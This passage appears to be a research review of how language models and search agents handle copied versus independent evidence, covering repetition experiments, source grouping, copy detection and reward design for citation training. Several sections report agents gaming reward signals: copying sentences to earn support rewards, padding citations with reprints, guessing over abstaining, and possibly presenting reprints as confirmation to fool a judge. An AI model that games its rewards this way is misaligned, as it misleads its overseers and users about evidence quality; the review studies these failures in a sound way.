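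Another, gentler note said that copies add nothing but that different reports from one source might add something, and it warned against both overcounting and undercounting. It did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it helped Haiku much less with exact copies, reducing its error by 0.003 instead of 0.030.

These cases are far easier than web research, where nobody supplies the correlation. In a smaller test, the researchers replaced the numerical details with a verbal description of how dependent the reports were. Opus then matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, compared with all 998 before. Some loss was unavoidable because the models no longer had the numbers needed to calculate it.

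### How models treat exact repeats

A model that already ignores copies doesn't need an instruction to do so. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine open models arithmetic problems and a calculator message reporting a wrong answer. They repeated the same message two, four or eight times and measured how far it shifted the odds from the correct answer towards the reported one.

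Repeating the message made little difference in most models. On a logarithmic scale, the shift for Llama 3.1 8B was 15.5 after one message and 14.9 after eight. If the model had treated each message as new evidence of equal strength, the shift would have been eight times as large. Gemma 4 E4B had the largest increase, from 22.6 to 28.6. In three of the models, the shift was at least 5% smaller after eight messages than after one.

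A distinct second message had more effect than a repeat, but less than it would have had alone. The combined shift fell short of the sum of the separate shifts by roughly 39% to 71% of the first shift. For two independent sources, the combined shift should equal that sum.

This result seems to conflict with the experiments on copied news, in which three copies persuaded some models much more than one did. In their work on record grouping, Liu and colleagues also found that showing a passage four times instead of once moved the choices of six models towards its answer by 9 to 52 percentage points. In that test the prompt contained two passages for the other side, so the copies could outnumber them. Repeated answers from one calculator also more obviously come from a single source than several separate records do.

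A model that ignores repeats can still give the first message too much weight. Even the smallest average shift after one calculator message, 14.6, corresponds to multiplying the odds of the wrong answer by about two million. The models had little reason to trust the calculator that much, and the first message left little for later ones to change.

### Splitting and merging groups by mistake

Liu and colleagues propose grouping the retrieved records by root before the model sees them. A program removes exact copies within each group and joins the remaining passages into a single record. The model then doesn't see reports from one root as separate sources, but it still gets the details that would be lost if a developer kept only one report per root.

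The grouping can be wrong. To measure the effect of grouping, the researchers tested four small open models on disputed claims and web questions. They divided four 40-word passages, all supporting one answer, into records in different ways without changing the words or their order.

Presenting four passages from one document as four records instead of one made a single source look like several, and raised the probability of the passages' answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record hid real corroboration and lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points.

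Some of this effect came from the extra labels and separators around four records. In a stricter comparison, both versions had six record slots and the same total length, but the passages filled one slot in one version and four in the other. The effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points but stayed in the expected direction in all 16 combinations of model and test, although four were small enough to be due to chance.

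The results were less consistent when the researchers wrote records about fictional products. When four records restated one advertising brief in different styles, splitting them raised their influence by 10 to 27 points in three models but lowered it by 4 points in Mistral 7B. When four records came from separate product tests, merging them reduced their influence in three models and slightly increased it in Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-8B, the order of the records mattered far more, as merging lowered their influence by 41 points in one order and raised it by 50 in the other. Developers can control how many records a model sees, but they can't assume it will give each record equal weight.

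The number of groups also doesn't show which statements came from the same witness. Suppose four passages about Prague come from two witnesses, two from each. One passage says that the official took an envelope from the courier, another says that the courier's envelope contained cash, and the other two describe the lobby. If one witness made both statements about the envelope, that person has described the whole payment, but if each witness made one, somebody still has to show that they mean the same envelope. There are two groups either way, so an agent should keep each witness's statements together as well as count the witnesses.

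### Why the text may not reveal the roots

Liu and colleagues supplied the correct groups themselves, because finding them is a separate problem. They proved that a program reading only the text can always recover the roots if and only if no two possible situations have the same text but different roots.

Suppose two newspapers print the sentence "The official arrived at nine." Each reporter may have asked a different hotel employee, or one may have copied the other. The program gets identical text in both cases, so it must give the same answer about whether the reports are independent, and that answer will be wrong in one of them. A more capable model has the same problem unless it has information from outside the text.

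In Bara's example, two reports agree that a statement is true, each report is right 70% of the time, and the statement had a 50% probability before either report. If one report copied the other, the probability rises to 70%. If their errors are independent, the odds are 0.7²/0.3², which gives 84%. A reader who can't tell which case applies and settles on a single probability will be off by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

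Text can still provide clues, since near-identical wording suggests copying. In the records about fictional products, programs that looked for matching wording found none of the groups that shared a brief. A program that compared meanings sorted both kinds of record correctly, but the researchers had written those records from deliberately regular templates. Bara got a less encouraging result with a program that grouped the model's written explanations by similarity. Rewording the evidence changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of roots changed it by only 0.04.

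To distinguish between the two newspapers, an agent would do better to look for the reporters' accounts of how they learned the time. If it finds none, it can report both probabilities or use the lower one.

### Shared mistakes as a sign of copying

Shared mistakes can be a better clue to copying than similar wording. Two careful sources will often agree on the truth because there is only one right answer, but they are much less likely to make the same mistake independently because there are many ways to be wrong. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) used shared false values to detect copying between websites, and gave the copied evidence less weight.

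Suppose two websites give the year a hotel opened. An independent site has an 80% chance of giving the right year and a 2% chance of giving each of ten wrong ones. A copier always gives the same year as the site it copied.

| Both sites give | Chance if the second site copies | Chance if it is independent | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right year | 100% | 80% | 1.25 |
| The same wrong year | 100% | 2% | 50 |

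One shared mistake is much stronger evidence of copying than one shared correct answer. The evidence is weaker if the mistake is easy to make, such as giving the year a hotel's building was finished instead of the year the hotel opened. Shared errors also linked the Italian report on Niger's uranium to the forged documents.

The method requires some idea of which values are false. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, explains how this can become circular. If a program takes the most common answer as the truth, and a large group of copiers supplies that answer, their shared mistakes look like shared correct answers. The program then finds no sign of copying in the group it most needs to detect.

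Berti-Equille tested 13 AI agents, built on five models, on multiple-choice exam questions. Six of the agents used Llama 3.2 and were right less than half the time, but they often agreed with each other. Older methods that estimate reliability from agreement ranked this group as the most reliable, and did worse than a simple majority vote.

Her method groups agents that share an underlying model or that give the same answers unusually often, whether or not those answers seem right. Each member of a group of k agents then gets about 1/k of a vote. On 160 questions, this gave 72% correct answers, against 62% for a majority vote. On 10,000 questions, the advantage was smaller, at 71% against 67%.

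Across 2,852 combinations of agents, reducing a group's votes improved accuracy when the largest group was weaker than the other agents and lowered it when that group was the strongest. Frequent agreement can come from accuracy as well as copying. Two independent agents that are each right 95% of the time will agree on at least 90% of questions, so a program that groups them for agreeing would penalise them for their accuracy.

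Berti-Equille found no statistic that could distinguish the two situations without some known answers. But on three of the four sets of questions, choosing the agent that did best on 20 questions with known answers was more accurate than any method of combining votes. Those 20 were of the same kind as the rest of the set, so the result doesn't show that an agent's good record carries over to other kinds of question.

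## Training a search agent to cite independent evidence

A developer can group an agent's sources or adjust its votes without changing the model, or can train the model to look for independent evidence itself. Developers already train many search agents with reinforcement learning. The model answers a question several times, a program scores each answer, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The agent learns to do whatever earns a high score, and the score usually depends on whether the final answer matches a known correct one.

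### Why a score for correct answers is not enough

A common training method compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = score − average score of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose a group has two of the "1945" answers from Zhao and colleagues, one with separate roots and one with a shared root. Both score 1, so the average is 1 and both advantages are 0. Training therefore does not favour the independent documents.

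Rewarding a search agent for correct answers can make it more susceptible to copied claims. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) added eight rewordings of a false claim to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages and left the passage with the right answer in place. Qwen2.5-7B switched to the false answer on 61% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Search-R1, an agent trained from that model with this kind of reward, switched on 66%.

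The same training made Qwen2.5-7B much less likely to decline a question. When the researchers deleted the evidence for an answer, the model declined 47% of the time before training and 3% to 14% afterwards. This follows from the scores. If a wrong answer and a refusal both score 0, a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth more than a refusal. If a wrong answer costs λ points instead, a guess with probability p of being right is worth

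p − (1 − p)λ,

which is positive only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50%. With the penalty of 0.1 that Yang and colleagues used in their own training method, the threshold is only 9%.

Scoring the citations as well as the answer doesn't solve the problem, because three reprints of a claim all support it. It can also create new shortcuts. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) examined rewards for writing sentences that the sources support. Sentences the models wrote themselves lacked support 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as sentences they copied, so the models learned to copy. Common defences against copying led to other shortcuts. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes a reward for citing every fact in a chain that leads to the answer. This comes closer to testing the linking step, but all the facts in the chain can still come from one informant.

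### Six checks on one answer

Zhao and colleagues wanted a score that depends on whether the cited evidence is independent. Their judge, a language model, reads the question, the retrieved documents and the answer with its citations. It works through up to six layers of checks and stops at the first failure. The answer's label is the number of the failed layer, or 7 if no layer fails.

Suppose an agent answers that the official took a payment in Prague, and cites the original report and one of the news articles that copied it. The judge would proceed as follows:

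1. The main allegation, which the instructions call the "core claim", has a citation to a relevant document that exists. The answer passes.
2. At least two cited documents support the core claim. The answer passes.
3. The two documents need at least two evidence roots. The instructions tell the judge to ask of each source, "Where does THIS source's support for the core claim ultimately come from?" Both lead back to the informant, so the answer fails and gets a label of 3.

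If the agent cites the cleaner's statement instead of the news article, the answer passes the third layer. The judge then looks for conflicts among the documents. Suppose one is an interview in which the courier denies meeting the official. An answer that leaves out the denial gets a 4. An answer that says only that accounts differ gets a 5, because it doesn't say which source takes which position. The sixth layer tests whether the agent weighed the conflicting sources sensibly. An answer can pass by explaining that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

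If the documents don't conflict, there is no sixth layer, and the fifth instead tests whether the answer overstates them, for example by saying that the official regularly takes bribes.

For training, Zhao and colleagues convert the label into a score:

score = (label − 1)/6.

An answer that relies on reprints now scores 0.33, and one with two independent sources and no other faults scores 1. In a group with one of each, the average score is 0.67, so training favours the answer with independent sources.

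The low end of the scale has a flaw, though. An agent that cites only the informant's report gets a 2, for a score of 0.17. If it adds a reprint, it gets a 3, for a score of 0.33, so the scale rewards padding. An answer that makes no factual claim, because the documents support none, fails the first layer and scores 0. It would be better to score an honest answer from one source at least as high as an answer that presents a reprint as a second source.

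### Building examples that real searches rarely supply

Of Yuanbao's 256 real answers, 85 (33.2%) failed the third layer and another 85 passed every layer. Only 21 reached the test of whether an answer attributes a conflict to particular sources, and two failed the sixth layer. A judge trained on answers like these would have many examples of missing citations but almost none of badly weighed conflicts. A larger set of answers that Zhao and colleagues generated with Qwen3-8B had 2,636 examples for the first layer and 72 for attributing conflicts.

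They therefore built examples for each of the nine routes through the tree. They started with a real question and the documents Yuanbao had retrieved, identified the core claim, and grouped the supporting documents by root. If a route needed something the documents lacked, such as a conflict, they added invented documents. After that, they left the documents unchanged and rewrote the answer so that it would fail at the intended layer.

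At first, a simple rule identified 90.5% of the invented documents with no false alarms, because they were short, had neatly formatted dates and contained no leftover web clutter. A model could have learned to spot these documents instead of tracing claims to their original sources. Zhao and colleagues then matched the format of the surrounding documents, inserted the invented ones at random positions and put the same number of them in every example, after which the rule found none.

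Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the intended route on 1,718 of 1,856 test items. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, then judged these items separately, and their answers counted as agreement only if they matched the whole route. Human experts read the items and removed 332 whose verdicts they disagreed with and 226 that were too easy, leaving 1,160.

Both later judges had reproduced the route for 692 of the remaining items, but only one had done so for the other 468 (40%). The experts could also see the models' verdicts when making their decisions, so their approval is not an entirely independent check.

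To test whether the built examples helped, Zhao and colleagues trained reward models on equal numbers of built and naturally occurring examples from the same questions. The built examples raised accuracy by 12.6 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 20.2 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. Some of this advantage may come from familiarity, because the same process produced both the built examples and the test items. The comparison doesn't show how much better the models would judge ordinary search results.

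### Teaching a small model to judge

The main training run for the answering agent needed about 300,000 judgements, which would be expensive with a large model, so Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to make them. They built 4,607 more examples from separate questions and split them into 17,477 decisions, one for each layer that an answer reached.

In the first stage of training, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote out its reasoning and verdict for every decision. The researchers discarded some of these examples, mainly those with a wrong verdict, and trained the small model to reproduce the remaining 14,876. In the second stage, the small model judged each decision eight times and earned a point whenever its verdict matched the known one. The researchers balanced the examples so that every possible verdict at every layer appeared equally often.

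The table shows how often each model gave the right label on the 1,160 test items.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 42% |
| Imitation only | 55% | 56% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 74% | 77% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 84% | 83% |

Reinforcement learning contributed more than imitation, but it worked better after imitation. Rewarding the right verdict doesn't show the model how to reach it, but the teacher's reasoning provides examples. The 4B model ended up well ahead of its teacher, which was right only 52% of the time, because the researchers had removed the teacher's wrong verdicts and used known labels in the second stage. Among the untrained models, only GLM-5.3-Flash did better than the trained 4B model, at 87%, and it has 80 times as many parameters.

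An accuracy of 84% still means about one wrong label in six, and it matters whether the errors are false positives or false negatives. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, found that judges with similar overall scores on citations had quite different rates of the two. A judge that sometimes mistakes reprints for independent sources does limited harm in a one-off evaluation, but if it supplies the reward, training will favour the kinds of reprint it mislabels.

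### What the answering agent learned

Zhao and colleagues then used the 4B judge to train Qwen3-8B to write answers. The model received a question and a fixed set of retrieved documents, and could not search again. After 200 training steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the model's answers to 512 questions. The mean label rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

| Label | Fault | Answers before | Answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
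| 1 | No valid citation | 186 (36%) | 20 (4%) |
| 2 | Only one supporting source | 42 (8%) | 4 (1%) |
| 3 | Several sources with one root | 123 (24%) | 172 (34%) |
| 4 | Ignores a conflict | 63 (12%) | 110 (21%) |
| 5 | Overstates the evidence, or is vague about a conflict | 53 (10%) | 123 (24%) |
| 6 | Weighs conflicting sources badly | 20 (4%) | 33 (6%) |
| 7 | None | 25 (5%) | 50 (10%) |

The number of answers that failed the independence test rose from 123 to 172 because many answers that had lacked citations now reached the test. The failure rate fell, from 43% of 284 answers before training to 35% of 488 afterwards. The agent got better at choosing independent sources, but by much less than the mean label suggests.

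Among answers with at least two supporting sources, the mean label also rose only from 4.16 to 4.34, so most of the overall increase came from the agent citing two or more relevant pages instead of one or none. Zhao and colleagues argue that the agent learned more than the citation format, because more answers reached the later layers. More answers did reach those layers, but an answer can do so just by gaining a second citation. The answers that newly had two sources may also have been for harder questions, in which case the rise from 4.16 to 4.34 understates the improvement.

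Some of the 172 failures may have been unavoidable. If all the retrieved documents that support the claim have the same root, the agent can't cite independent evidence, and no truthful answer can get a label above 3. Zhao and colleagues planned to use this limit, which they call the "honest ceiling", to detect cheating. An answer above the ceiling would mean either that the judge made a mistake or that the agent had learned to present reprints as confirmation. They describe the check but report no result, so it is unknown how many of the 316 answers with labels of 4 or more had labels that their documents couldn't justify.

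Using Gemini for the final judgements was a sensible precaution, because the agent might have learned to exploit the 4B judge's particular mistakes. But Gemini followed the same instructions at every layer and had also screened the test items. If the instructions contain a mistake, both judges will probably repeat it.

The training also ignored whether answers were correct, and the final evaluation didn't measure correctness. Zhao and colleagues say that their judge should supplement a check for correctness. Otherwise, an agent could earn a 7 by citing two independent sources that are both wrong.

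### Does the judge test the right claim?

The judge's instructions are promising, since they refer to the core claim throughout. At the second layer, the judge must fail an answer if only one of its sources is relevant to that claim. Two documents about the flight should therefore not count as corroboration of the payment.

But this works only if the judge takes the payment to be the core claim at every layer. Each layer is a separate request, and only the first requires the judge to list the core claims. The later requests contain the question, the documents and the answer, but not the list. The judge could therefore check whether the payment has a citation at one layer and whether the hotel stay has independent roots at another. The list can also contain up to three claims, and the instructions don't specify whether each one needs two roots.

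The word "support" is a bigger problem. Suppose the agent cites the informant's report and the hotel's guest register as evidence of the payment. The register shows that both men stayed at the same hotel, so a lenient judge could accept it as "supporting content". The judge would then count two roots, the informant and the hotel's record, and pass the answer, although only the informant alleges a payment. The instructions don't require the judge to consider whether each source would support the payment without the other.

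The fifth layer might still catch this, because it tests for overstatement. But the examples in its instructions cover scope and terminology, such as describing a regional fact as global or a successful trial as official approval. They don't include combining several true facts into a conclusion that none of the documents states. The trained 4B judge was also weakest on this layer, scoring 0.71 compared with 0.89 on independence, where 1 is perfect.

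None of the nine kinds of test item combines independently sourced details with a conclusion from one root, so the judge's 84% doesn't show how it would handle such an item. A developer could add these items in pairs. Both answers in a pair would allege the payment and cite the informant's report, but one would also cite the guest register and the other the cleaner. The judge should give the answer citing the register a 2 and pass the answer citing the cleaner on the independence test. If it passes both, it is counting support for the details as support for the conclusion.

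### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues trained a model in a narrower skill, giving the same answer whether a source's statement appears once or twice. They had first shown why this was needed by giving 13 models conflicting tables of facts, one from a government agency and the other from social media.

When the table from one social media account appeared twice, the models' preference shifted towards it by 30 percentage points on average. When the two copies came from different accounts, the shift was 34 points. When a single table named both accounts as its sources, the shift was only 6 points. The models responded mainly to the repeated text, and hardly at all to the number of accounts behind it.

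The remedy is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's output. The teacher is an unmodified copy of Gemma 3 4B that is given each conflicting table once. The student is the same model with a small number of trainable parameters added, and it is given one of the tables twice. If the teacher assigns the government's figure a 70% probability and the student assigns it 40%, training moves the student towards 70%, so nobody has to know which figure is right.

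Write u for a prompt without repetition and r for the same prompt with one table repeated. The training minimises

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher on u, student on u) + 0.8 × D(teacher on u, student on r),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The part with a weight of 0.2 keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the original ones, and the part with a weight of 0.8 makes it ignore repetition.

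Schuster and colleagues trained the student model with newspapers and named individuals as sources, then tested it with government agencies and social media. They also told it to consider the credibility of sources. Before training, repeating an unattributed claim shifted the model's preference away from a government source by 45.9 points. After training, the shift was 9.6 points, 79% smaller. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source over an unattributed claim.

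In such a simple setting, a program could have deleted the duplicate tables. Training would be more useful where repetition is harder to recognise, but the experiment didn't test rewordings or long articles. Its examples also never include a genuine second witness who should change the answer, so a model that learned to ignore all additional support could do well. The student also copies the teacher's preferences, including any bad ones.

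### Training a model on exact probabilities

A better training set would include both repeated reports and new observations, with the right response to each. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one from invented yes-or-no questions. Each prompt gives the starting probability, every source's past record, and the origin of every report, so a program can calculate the correct probability with Bayes' rule.

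If a source has been right c times and wrong w times, and any level of reliability was equally likely before we saw that record, the probability that its next observation is right is

(c + 1)/(c + w + 2).

For a source with eight right and two wrong, this is 9/12, or 75%. Starting from even odds, one report of "yes" from this source makes "yes" 75% likely. The effect of another "yes" depends on where it comes from:

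| Additional report | Correct probability |
|---|---|
| Someone relays the same observation | 75% |
| The same source makes a new observation | 88% |
| A different source with the same record makes a new observation | 90% |

A new observation from the same source counts slightly less than one from another source because we aren't sure how reliable the first source is. If it is less reliable than its record suggests, both of its observations are weaker evidence.

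Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, on 4,000 families of related prompts. They penalised a model if its answer changed when a prompt only added relayed reports or reordered new observations. They also penalised it if a new observation changed the answer by the wrong amount, regardless of how many relayed reports came before it. For comparison, they trained the same models on the correct probabilities for individual prompts, without these penalties.

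After eight relayed reports, the comparison version of Qwen3-4B had changed its log-odds by 1.01 on average, enough to move a probability from 50% up to 73% or down to 27%. With the rules, the average change was 0.09, enough to move 50% to 52%. The results for Phi-4-mini were similar.

The models still responded to new reports, which addresses the main weakness of training on repetition alone. In pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a report was a copy or a new observation, the response of the comparison version of Qwen3-4B changed by about 3% of the correct amount, while the response of the version with the rules changed by about 78%.

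However, the comparison is somewhat unfair because the version with the rules trained on 13 prompts from each family, while the comparison version trained on seven, none of which contained a relayed report. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing relayed reports rather than from the rules. The error in the size of updates also fell by only 41% to 44%, so the models still often updated by the wrong amount.

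Most importantly, every prompt correctly states which reports derive from which, whereas a retrieval agent would have to find this out before it could use what it had learned. The method fits well with a program that traces reports to their original sources, but if that program made a mistake, the calculation would be precise but based on the wrong number of observations.

### Training the search itself

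Zhao, Schuster and Huang all gave their models the documents to read. Yang and colleagues found that copies of a false claim do much of their harm during the search, by filling the top results and causing the agent to stop searching. When an agent retrieved the passage with the real evidence, it followed a false claim with eight copies in 25% to 34% of cases, about as often as it followed one with a single copy. When it never retrieved that passage, it followed the claim with eight copies in 70% to 85% of cases. The questions on which agents found the evidence may have been easier, but judging retrieved documents better can't help an agent that never retrieves the passage it needs.

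Their training method starts with demonstrations. A larger model receives the titles of the articles that lead to the answer and searches past the copies to reach them. The researchers remove this hint from the record and train the smaller model to imitate the search. They then use reinforcement learning with these scores:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Right answer, and the agent retrieved the real evidence | 1 |
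| Refusal when the evidence is missing | 1 |
| Right answer without the real evidence | 0.25 |
| Refusal when the evidence is available | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −0.1 |

A separate bonus rewards the agent for reaching the evidence, whatever it then answers.

Given eight copies of a false claim, Qwen2.5-7B followed the claim 59% of the time before training and 29% afterwards. Training also raised the share of searches that retrieved the real evidence from 7% to 26%. When training penalised wrong answers but did not include the demonstrations, the model followed the claim 69% of the time. An untrained agent rarely searches past the copies, so reinforcement learning has few successful searches to reinforce.

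The trained agent still missed the evidence in about three-quarters of searches, and only 17% of its answers were right. It declined to answer 38% of the time when the evidence was missing and 28% of the time when it was available, so its refusals were a weak indication of whether evidence existed. The researchers treated one passage per question as authoritative, so the agent learned to look for an original source but not to compare two independent ones.

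Wang and colleagues found that rewarding a search agent for finding distinct sources can lead it to find fewer of them. They trained Qwen3-4B to explore graphs of studies, with a bonus for reaching new studies and a penalty for returning to old ones. Its accuracy on invented claims rose by about 41 percentage points, but it typically stopped after two steps and reached a smaller share of the available studies. On real scientific claims, its accuracy fell by 3.6 points. When they removed the bonus, the agent found more new studies. The penalty may have taught the agent to stop early, since that is the easiest way to avoid repeating a source.
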